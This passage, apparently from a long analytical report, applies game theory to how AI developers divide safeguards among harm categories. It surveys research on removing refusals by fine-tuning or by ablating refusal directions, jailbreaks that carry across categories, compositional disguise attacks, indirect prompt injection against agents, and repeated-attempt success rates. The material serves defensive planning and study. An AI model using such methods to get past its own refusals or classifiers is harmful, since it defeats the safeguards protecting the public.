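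Such a decoy is useful only against attackers who switch between categories of harm. If a developer left fraud poorly guarded to distract people from computer attacks, it would make fraud easier for those already set on it and would not divert those who wanted only to break into computers.

In Powell's basic model, a defender who can divide its spending finely makes the sites it protects equally attractive to attackers, as in Sonin's game with useless probes. Powell also considers a defender unsure of terrorists' preferred targets, and one who faces both terrorism and threats that don't respond to defences, such as natural outbreaks of disease. Fixed-aim attackers don't respond to defences either, so the developer has no reason to make categories equally attractive to them and should put its next unit of effort wherever it prevents the most damage.

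*A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* (2024) models a defender who doesn't know how much the attacker values each of two sites. The attacker sees the defender's allocation before choosing where to strike. In equilibrium, when the defender protects both sites, the attacker is more likely to strike the one where the defender expects to lose less.

A small example shows how a defender can achieve this. In the earlier game with two categories, one safeguard and useless probes, suppose computer attacks have a harm value of 2 and fraud has a value of 1. If the attacker shares these values, the defender does best by guarding against computer attacks two-thirds of the time, and expected damage is 0.67. But if the attacker wants only to succeed, however much harm results, the defender can guard against computer attacks slightly more than half the time. The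 attacker then chooses fraud, and expected damage is just over 0.5.

The testing game's assumption about values is therefore cautious. Its attacker does as much damage as he can, so a developer that follows the equilibrium plan can't suffer more expected damage from an attacker with the same means but different aims. The plan may still waste protection guarding against switches that no attacker would make.

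*Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019) analyzes General Lotto games in which battlefield values vary at random and only one player sees them. Suppose only one of two categories matters, each with equal probability, and the attacker has half the developer's effort. If both sides know which category matters, they put all their effort there and the attacker wins 25% of the time. If only the attacker knows, the developer has to split its effort equally, so the attacker faces only half of it and wins 50% of the time.

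In this example each category is worth the same to both sides, so it describes a developer that doesn't know which harms are serious, not one whose attackers have unusual aims. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty*, mention other work in which each side has its own values and neither knows the other's. They study uncertain budgets instead, and find that a player whose budget varies randomly and secretly does worse than it would with a fixed budget of the same average size that its opponent knew. Uncertainty about an attacker's strength may therefore harm a developer less than uncertainty about which category matters.

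Adversarial risk analysis handles uncertain aims more directly. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, describes the procedure:

1. The defender assigns probabilities to the different things the attacker might want and believe.
2. For each possible allocation, a computer repeatedly draws one set of aims and beliefs and works out what such an attacker would do.
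3. The defender chooses the allocation with the best average result.

The calculation grows quickly with the number of targets. In El-Amine's example, an exact solution takes over a million computations for two targets and about 10 quadrillion for five, so he developed a faster approximation. Finding the probabilities for the first step is a harder problem for an AI developer, because the misuse reports don't include them.

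### When half the attackers have a fixed aim

An example with two categories shows the effect of these probabilities. Suppose again that computer attacks have a harm value of 2, fraud has a value of 1, and the developer has one safeguard. Each attacker makes one attempt, which succeeds if the category is unguarded. Half the attackers are opportunists who share the developer's harm values and whose probes are 80% accurate. The other half want only to commit fraud.

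Let y be the probability that the developer guards computer attacks. Fraud is then open with probability y, so each fraudster does expected damage of y. An opportunist does

- 1.92 − 1.28y, if y is between 11% and 67%
- 1.28 − 0.32y, if y is between 67% and 97%
- y, if y is above 97%.

If every attacker were an opportunist, the developer should guard fraud 3% of the time to minimize average damage. If half are fraudsters, it should guard fraud a third of the time. In that case, if y is the share of time the developer doesn't guard fraud, average damage is 0.96 − 0.14y when y is below 67% and 0.64 + 0.34y just above it, so damage is lowest at 67%.

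The result depends on what the fixed-aim attackers want.

| The other half of the attackers | How often to guard computer attacks | Expected damage per attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Also opportunists | 97% | 0.97 |
| Want only fraud | 67% | 0.87 |
| Half want only fraud, half only computer attacks | 97% | 0.74 |
| Want only computer attacks | 100% | 0.50 |

Knowing that half the attackers won't switch is therefore not enough to choose the best allocation. In the third row, the best allocation is the same as if every attacker were an opportunist, because those who want only computer attacks offset the fraudsters.

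Guessing wrong about the attackers adds about 0.1 to expected damage in either direction. A developer that ignored the fraudsters and kept to 97% would suffer expected damage of 0.97 instead of 0.87. If it planned for fraudsters but every attacker was an opportunist, expected damage would be 1.07 instead of 0.97. That is worse than if it had always guarded against computer attacks, which would limit expected damage to 1.

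When one harm is much graver, it takes many more fixed-aim attackers to change the plan. If a computer attack is ten times as harmful as a fraud, the developer should guard against computer attacks about 99% of the time until fraudsters outnumber opportunists by more than five to one. Above ten to one, it should always guard against fraud. This calculation counts each fraudster's damage separately, whereas a box in Sonin's game can be destroyed only once. A developer facing many independent attackers therefore needs to estimate how many people want to cause each kind of harm and how much damage one success would do.

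## When protection or a jailbreak carries over between categories

In the games so far, guarding one harm category does nothing for the others, and a successful attack opens only the category it targets. Paarporn and Marden consider this independence a poor assumption for computer networks, where one weakness can compromise the whole system. It is also doubtful for language models, because the same model answers requests in every category. Training it to refuse help with fraud may also make it refuse more requests about break-ins. This spillover saves the developer effort, but using one model for every category may also let a universal jailbreak defeat the refusals in many of them at once.

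### Removing refusals in one category

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained away a model's refusals in one category and measured how often it still refused in six others. This is the reverse of the direct test for spillover, which would be to train a model to refuse requests in one category and then test it in the others. The researchers used two open models, Mistral and Qwen, with about seven billion parameters each, and targeted either cybersecurity or a category they call "safety". The table gives refusal rates for five of the seven categories.

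| | Mistral: original | Cyber refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Qwen: original | Cyber refusals removed | Safety refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% | 93% | 10% | 13% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% | 98% | 91% | 18% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 100% | 94.5% | 62% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 9.5% | 32% | 32% | 25% |

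Removing safety refusals reduced cyber refusals by as much as it reduced safety refusals, about 57 percentage points in Mistral and 80 in Qwen. Removing cyber refusals had a much smaller effect on safety refusals, which fell by 30 points in Mistral and 7 in Qwen, while cyber refusals fell by 61 and 83 points, respectively.

One likely reason is that "safety" is a broad category. Mushtaq and colleagues took the safety prompts from general collections of harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 sort them. When they examined Mistral's internal activity before removing any refusals, the pattern for safety overlapped with those for all the other categories, while the pattern for cybersecurity mainly resembled safety. Such overlap might therefore predict spillover, though two interventions are too few to establish this. Qwen may also have become less likely to refuse prompts of any kind, since its refusals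 of harmless test prompts fell from 51.5% to 10.5% when it lost its safety refusals.

Mushtaq and colleagues then tried to limit the damage by adding refusal examples from the other categories to the training data. This restored Mistral's cyber refusals fully, to 69.5%, but its bias refusals only to 56.5%. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) describes broader damage. Training on a few examples from one of five categories let attacks on nearly every other category succeed more than 85% of the time within ten tries.

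These experiments show that a loss of refusals can spread between categories, but protection may not spread as easily. Spillover can even be negative, since extra safety training made the small Qwen model discussed earlier harder to break on harassment but, by one measure, easier to exploit on cybercrime.

### One refusal mechanism or several

Research on how refusal works inside a model helps explain why spillover is uneven. Each layer of a language model represents a request as a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a high-dimensional space. Subtracting the average point for requests the model answers from the average for requests it refuses gives a direction associated with refusal. Adding that direction to the model's activity can make it refuse harmless requests, and removing it can suppress refusals.

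In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controlled refusal in the models they studied. If refusal depended only on that direction, protection would hold or fail in all harm categories at once. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes two 2025 papers that complicated this view. One found families of directions that could control refusal. The other found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

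In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared the activation directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. The refusals ranged from hate speech and crime to requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, with a typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusal.

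Joad and colleagues explain this by breaking the models' activity into simpler features. They found a small set of features common to all 11 kinds of refusal and many more that appeared in only one or a few. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated 70% to 87% of refusals of harmful requests, depending on the model, while removing the hate-speech direction eliminated only 0.4% to 19%.

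The evidence is less clear on how far the loss spreads among safety-related refusals. Joad and colleagues write that removing the general safety direction made refusals in other safety-related sets collapse, but their results table shows a loss of only 2% to 14%. The two results may come from different test prompts.

Another experiment isolated what is specific to each category. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of nearly identical requests for each of 11 categories, with only one harmful request in each pair. They used these to calculate a harm direction for each category, then subtracted the part it shared with harm in general. They added the remainder to the model's activity while it read harmless requests, and asked the model whether those requests could cause harm.

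The leftover signals for hate and violence and for adult content had the largest effects in all three models tested, while several others had almost none. The categories ranked similarly across the models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. The effect on refusals varied more, and a model may judge a request harmful without refusing it. In Qwen, the signal for hate and violence increased judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but produced refusals only 1% of the time.

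Park and colleagues also found that most category-specific signals strengthened the general harm signal in later layers. This fits *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), which concludes that a model first commits to refusing in a way common to all types of refusal, then adds the details specific to each type.

This suggests that improving how a model recognises one kind of harm may help only in that category, while strengthening its general tendency to refuse would help in many. An attack on that tendency could also expose many categories. The evidence comes from small models whose internal activity the researchers could change directly, which users of commercial models can't do.

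### How spillover changes the best division

To see how spillover affects the allocation problem, suppose computer attacks have a harm value of 1.5 and fraud has a value of 1. One unit of effort on a category would stop every attempt there, and half a unit would stop half of them. The developer has half a unit to divide between the two. Effort on one category also protects the other, at a fraction s of its full strength. The attacker sees how well each category is protected and makes one attempt where the expected damage is greatest.

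If the developer spends x on computer attacks, the expected damage is

- 1.5 × [1 − x − s(0.5 − x)] from an attempt at a computer attack
- 1 − (0.5 − x) − sx from an attempt at fraud.

The developer wants to make the larger of these as small as possible.

| Spillover (s) | Damage with an even split | Damage with all effort on computer attacks | Damage with the best split | Best share for computer attacks |
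|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Any |

Without spillover, the developer has to spend something on fraud, or attackers will switch to it. Once s reaches 0.5, effort on computer attacks protects fraud well enough to make this unnecessary. More generally, with a budget c below one unit and a graver category that is h times as harmful as the other, the developer should concentrate everything on the graver one when

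h ≥ (1 − sc) / (1 − c).

With half a unit, this threshold is 2 without spillover, 1.5 when s is 0.5, and 1 when spillover is complete.

Lopsided spillover can justify concentrating effort even when the harms are equal. Suppose effort on a broad category protects a narrow one at 90% of its strength, while effort on the narrow one protects the broad one at only 10%. The developer should then spend 90% of its effort on the broad category, which gives expected damage of 0.55, compared with 0.73 if it ignored spillover and divided its effort equally. The results for Mistral and Qwen were lopsided in this way, but they measured lost refusals, so they can't be used as values of s here.

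Spillover also reduces the benefit of hiding which category is guarded. Take two equally harmful categories and one lock, which stops every attempt in its own category and a fraction s of attempts in the other. If the attacker has one attempt, expected damage is 1 − s when he can see the lock and half that when he can't. The benefit of hiding the lock shrinks from 0.5 without spillover to 0.1 when s is 0.8.

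### One jailbreak in several categories

Jailbreaks can also carry over only partly. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) tested one method on GPT-5.4 with 20 harmful requests in six categories, repeating each request ten times. The model refused all 20 requests when asked directly, but the method succeeded in 24% of the 200 tries. It succeeded much more often on social harms, such as harassment and fraud, than on physical harms, such as violence and weapons. The paper suggests that safety training covers physical harms more heavily, but does not test this explanation.

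The paper gives a range of 18.6% to 30.4% for the overall success rate, but that range treats the 200 tries as independent. The tries used only 20 different requests, or about three per category, so the true uncertainty is larger. Still, the result shows why "universal" is a matter of degree. An attacker who knows that a method worked for fraud has learned something about its chances with weapons, but can't assume it will work equally well.

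Red-teamers have had less success against the strongest safeguards. In the tests described earlier, they found no single method that fully defeated Anthropic's weapons classifiers, and no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Each group tested only its own domain, so we can't tell from these results whether a method that defeated one set of safeguards would also defeat the other.

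### A game of intents and disguises

In the misuse cases, when a model refused, attackers mostly kept their aim and tried other wordings, models or companies. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of attacker, who starts with a harmful intent and looks for the best way to disguise it.

1. Chance selects the attacker's intent, i, with probability p(i).
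2. The attacker chooses a combination, s, of k "skills", which are ways of disguising a request, and writes a request that uses them.
3. The model answers, and a filter that sees both the request and the answer either blocks the exchange or lets it through.

The attacker's full payoff is w(i) × u(i, y) × (1 − D), where w(i) is how much the intent i matters to him, u(i, y) is how useful the answer y is to him, and D is 1 if the filter blocks the exchange and 0 if it doesn't. For their main results, Wu and colleagues simplify this to 1 − D, so every answer that gets through counts as a complete success. They include the importance of each intent in p(i) instead.

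The defender has a total effort of c to divide among all pairs of intents and skill combinations. If it spends r(i, t) on intent i disguised with combination t, its chance of catching intent i disguised with combination s is

a(i, s) = min{1, Σₜ T(t→s) × r(i, t)}.

The transfer matrix T measures how well effort against one disguise protects against another. If T(t→s) is 0.3, one unit of effort against disguise t protects against disguise s as much as 0.3 units of effort directly against s. Transfer happens only between disguises of the same intent, not between harm categories, so effort against disguised fraud never helps against disguised requests about weapons.

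The attacker knows how well the defender catches each disguise and uses the one it catches least often. His average chance of success in equilibrium is

J = 1 − max Σᵢ p(i) × minₛ a(i, s),

where the defender chooses its division of effort to achieve the maximum. If nothing transfers and there are N possible combinations, with N at least as large as c, this becomes

J = 1 − (c/N) × max p(i).

The defender has to cover all N disguises of an intent equally, because the attacker will use any gap. One unit of effort on an intent therefore improves its protection by only 1/N, and it does the most good on the most common intent. The defender puts all its effort into that intent and leaves the others unguarded. This is safe only because the attacker can't change his intent, whereas the opportunist described earlier would switch to another harm.

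For example, suppose an attacker has ten skills and five possible intents, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the defender has a total effort of 4. An attacker who uses one skill at a time succeeds 84% of the time. Combining two skills gives him 45 possible pairs and raises his success rate to 96%, and combining three gives him 120 combinations and raises it to 99%. The defender does worst when all intents are equally likely, which would raise the single-skill success rate to 92%. Wu and colleagues conclude that simply adding defensive capacity can't keep up with the growing number of combinations.

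This conclusion depends heavily on protection not transferring between disguises. If effort against each disguise worked at 30% strength against every other, the attacker in this example would succeed 50% of the time with single skills and 55% with pairs, so the extra combinations would hardly help him. With complete transfer, one unit of effort would protect an intent against every disguise, and he would succeed only 10% of the time.

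In an appendix, Wu and colleagues allow limited transfer by capping the total protection that each disguise can receive from effort on all disguises. This cap still allows a single defence that covers everything, although they say it rules one out. One broad defence could work fully against every disguise while no disguise received more than a modest total. To rule this out, they would have to cap the total protection that each defence can give. The main question about the game is therefore how widely real defences transfer, which can't be determined from the theory.

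The appendix also assumes that elaborate disguises make the answers less useful, because the attacker has to recover what he wanted from a disguised reply. Under that assumption, the attacker's best number of skills to combine is finite, so a developer can concentrate on moderately complicated attacks.

### Testing the game on real models

Wu and colleagues tested a two-stage attack, much like the probes and attempts of the testing game. An automated attacker first tried different disguises for 100 harmful intents to find where refusals were rarest. It then used those weak points to send 20 requests per intent. An attack counted as successful if the answer got past the filter and another model rated it at least slightly helpful.

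This attack succeeded 52% of the time against GPT-4, compared with 31% for the best of four existing methods, and 48% of the time against the newer GPT-4.1. Many of the successful answers provided little help, and those from GPT-4 scored about 1.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 4. In a comparison with human judgements, the rater also wrongly classed 12% of unhelpful answers as helpful.

The researchers then varied the number of disguises available against GPT-3.5.

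| Disguises available | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Failures predicted without transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 80% (starting point) |
| 5 | 31% | 69% | 32% |
| 10 | 45% | 55% | 16% |
| Pairs of the ten (45) | 50% | 50% | 4% |

The last column applies the formula for a game without transfer, in which the attacker's failures fall in inverse proportion to the number of disguises. More disguises helped the attacker, as Wu and colleagues emphasise, but far less than the formula predicts. Defences that work against several disguises at once could explain the difference, but so could probes that missed the weakest point or disguises that made the answers useless. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of transfer.

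Wu and colleagues propose misleading the attacker about which disguise works best. The defender can then guard only that disguise for each intent, starting with the most common intents. In the five-intent example, this reduces the attacker's success from 84% to 10%, the same as with complete transfer. To test the idea, they forced their attacker to use the best-guarded combinations, which reduced its success rate by between 40% and 71% on the four original target models. This estimates what successful deception would achieve, but they did not build a decoy and check whether an attacker would believe it.

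### When one jailbreak opens everything

A jailbreak that works in every category changes the problem more than partial spillover does. In the five-category example, with two well guarded categories, p = 0.5 and 80% accurate probes, an attacker with one attempt causes expected damage of 0.44. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he has a universal jailbreak, which he would use in all five categories. Expected damage rises to 5 × 0.1 + 0.44 × 0.9, or 0.90.

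| Change | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Guard a third category | 0.84 |
| Make probes useless | 0.77 |
| Halve the chance of a universal jailbreak | 0.67 |

The developer gains most by making universal jailbreaks rarer, even though only one attacker in ten has one. Adding a third safeguard or making probes useless would not reduce the damage done by an attacker with a universal jailbreak.

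A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between this shared weakness and the individual categories. In the earlier example, computer attacks are worth 1.5, fraud is worth 1, the developer has half a unit of effort, and there is no spillover. Suppose also that one unit of effort on shared protection would stop every universal attempt, and that a successful universal attempt opens both categories and does damage of 2.5. The attacker chooses between a universal attempt and an attempt on one category.

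The developer should put seven-eighths of its effort into shared protection and the rest into protection against computer attacks, which gives an expected damage of 1.41. If it put that last eighth into protection against fraud instead, expected damage would rise only to 1.50. If it ignored the universal jailbreak and divided all its effort between the two categories, expected damage would be 2.50 even with the best split.

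This is a weakest-link problem like the earlier game in which one breach is enough, except that the battlefields are methods of attack instead of harm categories. By the same formula, which Paarporn and Marden also give, a defender facing n equally exposed methods needs 5n times the attacker's effort to stop every attack 90% of the time, or 50 times as much for ten methods.

Defences that work against several methods reduce this burden. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn solve a case with two kinds of attack and two kinds of defence. The specialised defence stops only the first kind of attack, while the flexible defence can be divided between both. Suppose the attacker's efforts are 3 and 1, and the defender has 2 units of the specialised defence and 6 of the flexible one.

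| How the 6 units work | Chance of stopping both attacks |
|---|---|
| Only against the second attack | 30% |
| Against either attack, but at 80% strength against the first | 49% |
| Against both at once, but at 80% strength against the first | 70% |

The second row applies their formula to the case they study, where a unit moved to one attack no longer helps against the other. Red-teamers' time is flexible in this way. The third row adapts the formula to true spillover, where the same unit works against both attacks, as stronger general refusals might.

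Layered protection gives the developer another advantage, because an attacker who faces both refusal training and a classifier needs a method that defeats both. Paarporn and Marden describe a similar problem on networks, in which a defender succeeds by keeping at least one of several paths fully secure. Layering helps less if the layers share weaknesses, for instance because the developer trained them on similar data.

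Dividing safeguards by category still matters when a universal jailbreak defeats refusal training but not the special classifiers. Such a jailbreak opens all the categories that lack a classifier at once, as unlimited attempts would. With two classifiers and harm values of 100, 4, 3, 2 and 1, always guarding the two gravest categories limits the damage to 6. The random placement that was best against a single uninformed attempt would allow average damage of 8.3. Hiding the placement no longer helps, because the attacker doesn't have to choose a category.

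## Repeated attempts, patches and the difference between red teams and attackers

In the testing game, the attacker probes every category once and then makes a fixed number of attempts. Someone who wants to misuse a real model rarely has to separate the two, because a harmful request works as a probe if the model refuses it and as a successful attempt if it gets a useful answer. Either way, he can send another within seconds.

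### When every probe is also an attempt

If each try has a 1% chance of success and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A safeguard that stops 99% of tries therefore stops only about a third of the people who try 100 times.

A lock in the testing game protects its box against any number of bombs, but a safeguard that sometimes fails mostly just delays attackers. The table uses assumed success rates of 10% per try in an unprotected category and 0.1% per try in a protected one.

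| Independent tries | Chance of success, unprotected | Chance of success, protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

The safeguard makes a single try 100 times less likely to succeed, but after 1,000 tries the chances of at least one success in the two categories differ by less than a factor of two. The safeguard helps much more if something else limits the number of tries, such as account bans or the work each one takes.

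Attackers who share working methods need fewer tries each. Suppose 1,000 people each make ten tries at the protected category, and about ten of them succeed. If one of the ten publishes a reliable method, all 1,000 can use it. The relevant number of attempts is therefore the total made by everyone who shares.

A recent competition showed that one person's discovery can work across many scenarios and models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent reads while working for someone else. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine of 13 models.

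Attacks that beat strong models are also more likely to work on weak ones than the reverse. The 44 attacks in the researchers' test set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A developer with weak safeguards is therefore exposed to attacks developed against other companies' models.

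### Success against number of tries

Most of the recent measurements of repeated attempts concern prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence about misuse by a model's own users. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured repeated attempts on open-weight models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. The last column of the table shows the success rate that repeated attempts would have reached if they were independent and each had the same chance of success as the first.

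| Target | First try | Later tries, measured | Later tries, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 50.9% | 99.8% after 10 | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

Treating attempts as independent is a good approximation for the open-weight models, though less so when the attacker resends the same prompt, which lowers success after ten tries to about 94%. For Opus 4.5, the approximation works for ten tries but is very inaccurate for 100.

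The most likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time against 63% of the targets and never against the other 37%. The success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, which almost exactly matches the measurements. Other mixtures would also fit these three numbers, but a single value of p for all targets does not. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) explains the curve for jailbreaks similarly, using a model in which the chance of success varies widely between harmful requests. It finds no support for the simple power law reported in earlier work.

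*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found the same pattern in automated jailbreaks that revise a request after each refusal. With one such method, 247 of the 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, and few came after the third. If every step had the same low chance of success, the successes would have been spread evenly across the steps. An attacker should therefore switch from a repeatedly refused request to a different one sooner than the formula for independent tries implies.

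Extrapolating from a few tries can thus greatly exaggerate what a persistent attacker achieves, but testing each request only once can underestimate it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated unchanged harmful requests and got an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The rate fell to 50% under a stricter judge that assessed the answers themselves, and to 42% in the researchers' informal reading. Changing the number and arrangement of tries also reversed which of two attacks looked stronger.

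The setting matters as much as the number of tries. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts that VentureBeat describes. On the graphical interface, the attack success rate after 200 tries was still 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards, down from 78.6% without them.

### How fast patches come and whether they last

A developer can respond to a successful jailbreak by retraining a classifier or the model itself, or by changing the model's system prompt. The testing game doesn't allow such responses, because the locks stay where they are.

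The example with the clearest dates is the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, and Anthropic announced the improved classifier on 30 June. The patch therefore took at most about 18 days from the order, and the model was offline during that time. Anthropic has since opened a reporting programme on HackerOne and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. It promises to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

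Some jailbreaks can't be fixed quickly. Anthropic's draft severity scale has five levels, each several times as serious as the one below, and assessors may raise a jailbreak's level if it exploits a basic ability of the model that would take a long time to patch.

The new classifier still misses the reported technique in just under 1% of cases. If the misses were independent and each counted as a success, 100 tries could again give an attacker up to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. According to Anthropic, however, the answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help with an attack. The miss rate for the original technique doesn't show whether small changes to it would get past the classifier, which is the greater uncertainty.

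Evidence on whether patches last is thin and mixed. Anthropic found no sign of a jailbreak of critical severity, the top level of its scale, in Fable 5.1 two months later, which does not rule out less severe ones. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including weapons and computer attacks. The developer had evidently not patched the jailbreak in the new release.

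Google's models seem to have become more resistant to attack between versions. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favors the newer model, because the collection included attacks chosen because they had worked on the older one. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. An attacker who has paid this once can keep using the method until somebody patches it.

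Patching faster can reduce the time a model is vulnerable more than making it harder to break. Suppose attackers need 60 days after each patch to find another working method, and the developer learns of each method at once and takes 18 days to patch it. The model is then vulnerable for 18 days in every 78, or 23% of the time. Patching in two days would reduce this to 3%. Making the model twice as hard to break, so that attackers need 120 days, would reduce it only to 13%.

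But faster patching helps little when detection is slow. If the developer takes 30 days to learn of each new method, the model is vulnerable 44% of the time, and patching in two days instead of 18 reduces that only to 35%.

### Dividing a budget between prevention and response

*Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) studies this link between detection and response. Its model is about computers on a network, so applying it to harm categories is an extension. A compromised computer would correspond to a category with a working jailbreak, and a sensor to the developer's monitoring. This time the defender receives the imperfect reports.

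The model has two stages.

1. The defender spends x on prevention at each site. If the attacker's effort there is Y, the chance of compromise is Y/(Y + x).
2. A sensor at each site reports "compromised" or "safe", with known rates of missed compromises and false alarms. The defender updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule and divides the rest of the budget among the sites. If it spends r on a compromised site, recovery takes 1 + ε/(δ + r) on average, where δ is the response capacity already there and ε sets how much slower recovery is when capacity is short.

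The defender wants to minimise the total time that sites stay compromised, weighted by their value. The researchers derive a formula for the best response spending given any set of reports. Each site that gets money should end up with total capacity, including what it already had, proportional to the square root of the product of its value and the probability that it is compromised (and ε, if ε differs between sites). All else equal, a category four times as likely as another to have a working jailbreak would get twice the capacity.

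They solve numerically for the best spending on prevention. They also state as a theorem that better sensors always call for at least as much prevention and so leave less for response. Their simulations agree, but the proof's steps from one quantity to the next are loose, and the result isn't true in general. The table applies their model to two equally valuable sites with a total budget of 10, Y = 0.1 at each site and ε = 30.

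| Response capacity already at each site (δ) | Share for prevention, useless sensors | Share for prevention, perfect sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 53% |
| 3 | 84% | 71% |

Perfect sensors raise spending on prevention slightly when the sites have no existing capacity, as the theorem predicts, but lower it when each site already has some. Without sensors, the defender has to spread its response money over both sites, where it adds little to the existing capacity, so prevention is the better use. Perfect sensors let the defender send all its response money to the site that needs it.

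The researchers also suggest that sensors help mainly by encouraging prevention rather than by making the response more precise. In the second row of the table, perfect sensors cut the expected loss by 19%, and about four-fifths of that reduction would remain if spending on prevention stayed the same. An AI developer that already has a standing response team may therefore do best to move money from prevention to response when its monitoring improves.

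In a two-site simulation by Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues, perfect sensors were most valuable when one site had roughly a 10% chance of compromise. When the chance is much lower, there is seldom anything to find, and when it is much higher, the defender would prepare to respond anyway. This is a reason to monitor categories that look fairly safe. However, the model fixes the attacker's effort at each site, so he neither probes nor moves to the less protected site. The researchers leave adaptive attackers to later work.

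### Two dynamic games for language models

In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Han and Zhu (2025) model an attacker who adapts. The two sides take turns in a conversation. The defender accepts, rejects or redirects a request, and the attacker sees the response and chooses the next prompt. If the conversation ends in a jailbreak, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets −1. Otherwise both get 0.

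Han and Zhu define an equilibrium for this game, in which each side plays its best move from every point in the conversation. They also define a local version for use in practice, which holds when a prompt is blocked and similar prompts rarely succeed. They prove no theorems about either. The full game is also too easy for the defender. It can get its best possible payoff, 0, by refusing everything, because there is no penalty for refusing honest users.

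The practical part is a defence that stores every prompt that has caused a jailbreak, simulates what an attacker might try next, and blocks new prompts very close in meaning to a known or simulated jailbreak. Han and Zhu tested it against an automated attacker that focuses on the lines of attack that have worked best so far. The table gives averages over five runs of 100 rounds.

| Model | Jailbreaks without the defence | Jailbreaks with it |
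|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.0 | 23.4 |

On DeepSeek-V3, the defence prevented 71% of jailbreaks over 50 rounds, 62% over 100 and 50% over 200. Against an attacker who searched without learning from past successes, it prevented about three-quarters at all three lengths. The defence therefore seems to become less effective over time against an attacker who learns, though there were only five runs. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that the defence hardly affects ordinary users, but they did not test it on ordinary requests.

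*Joint Optimization of Prompt Security and System Performance in Edge-Cloud LLM Systems* (Huang, Meng and Jia, 2025) studies how to divide detection among requests when checking all of them would take too long. Small servers near the users receive the requests and select which to check before passing them to a large model. In each period, a server updates its estimate of how likely each request is to be malicious, using earlier detection results and the request's similarity to known malicious ones. It then estimates how many checks are worth making.

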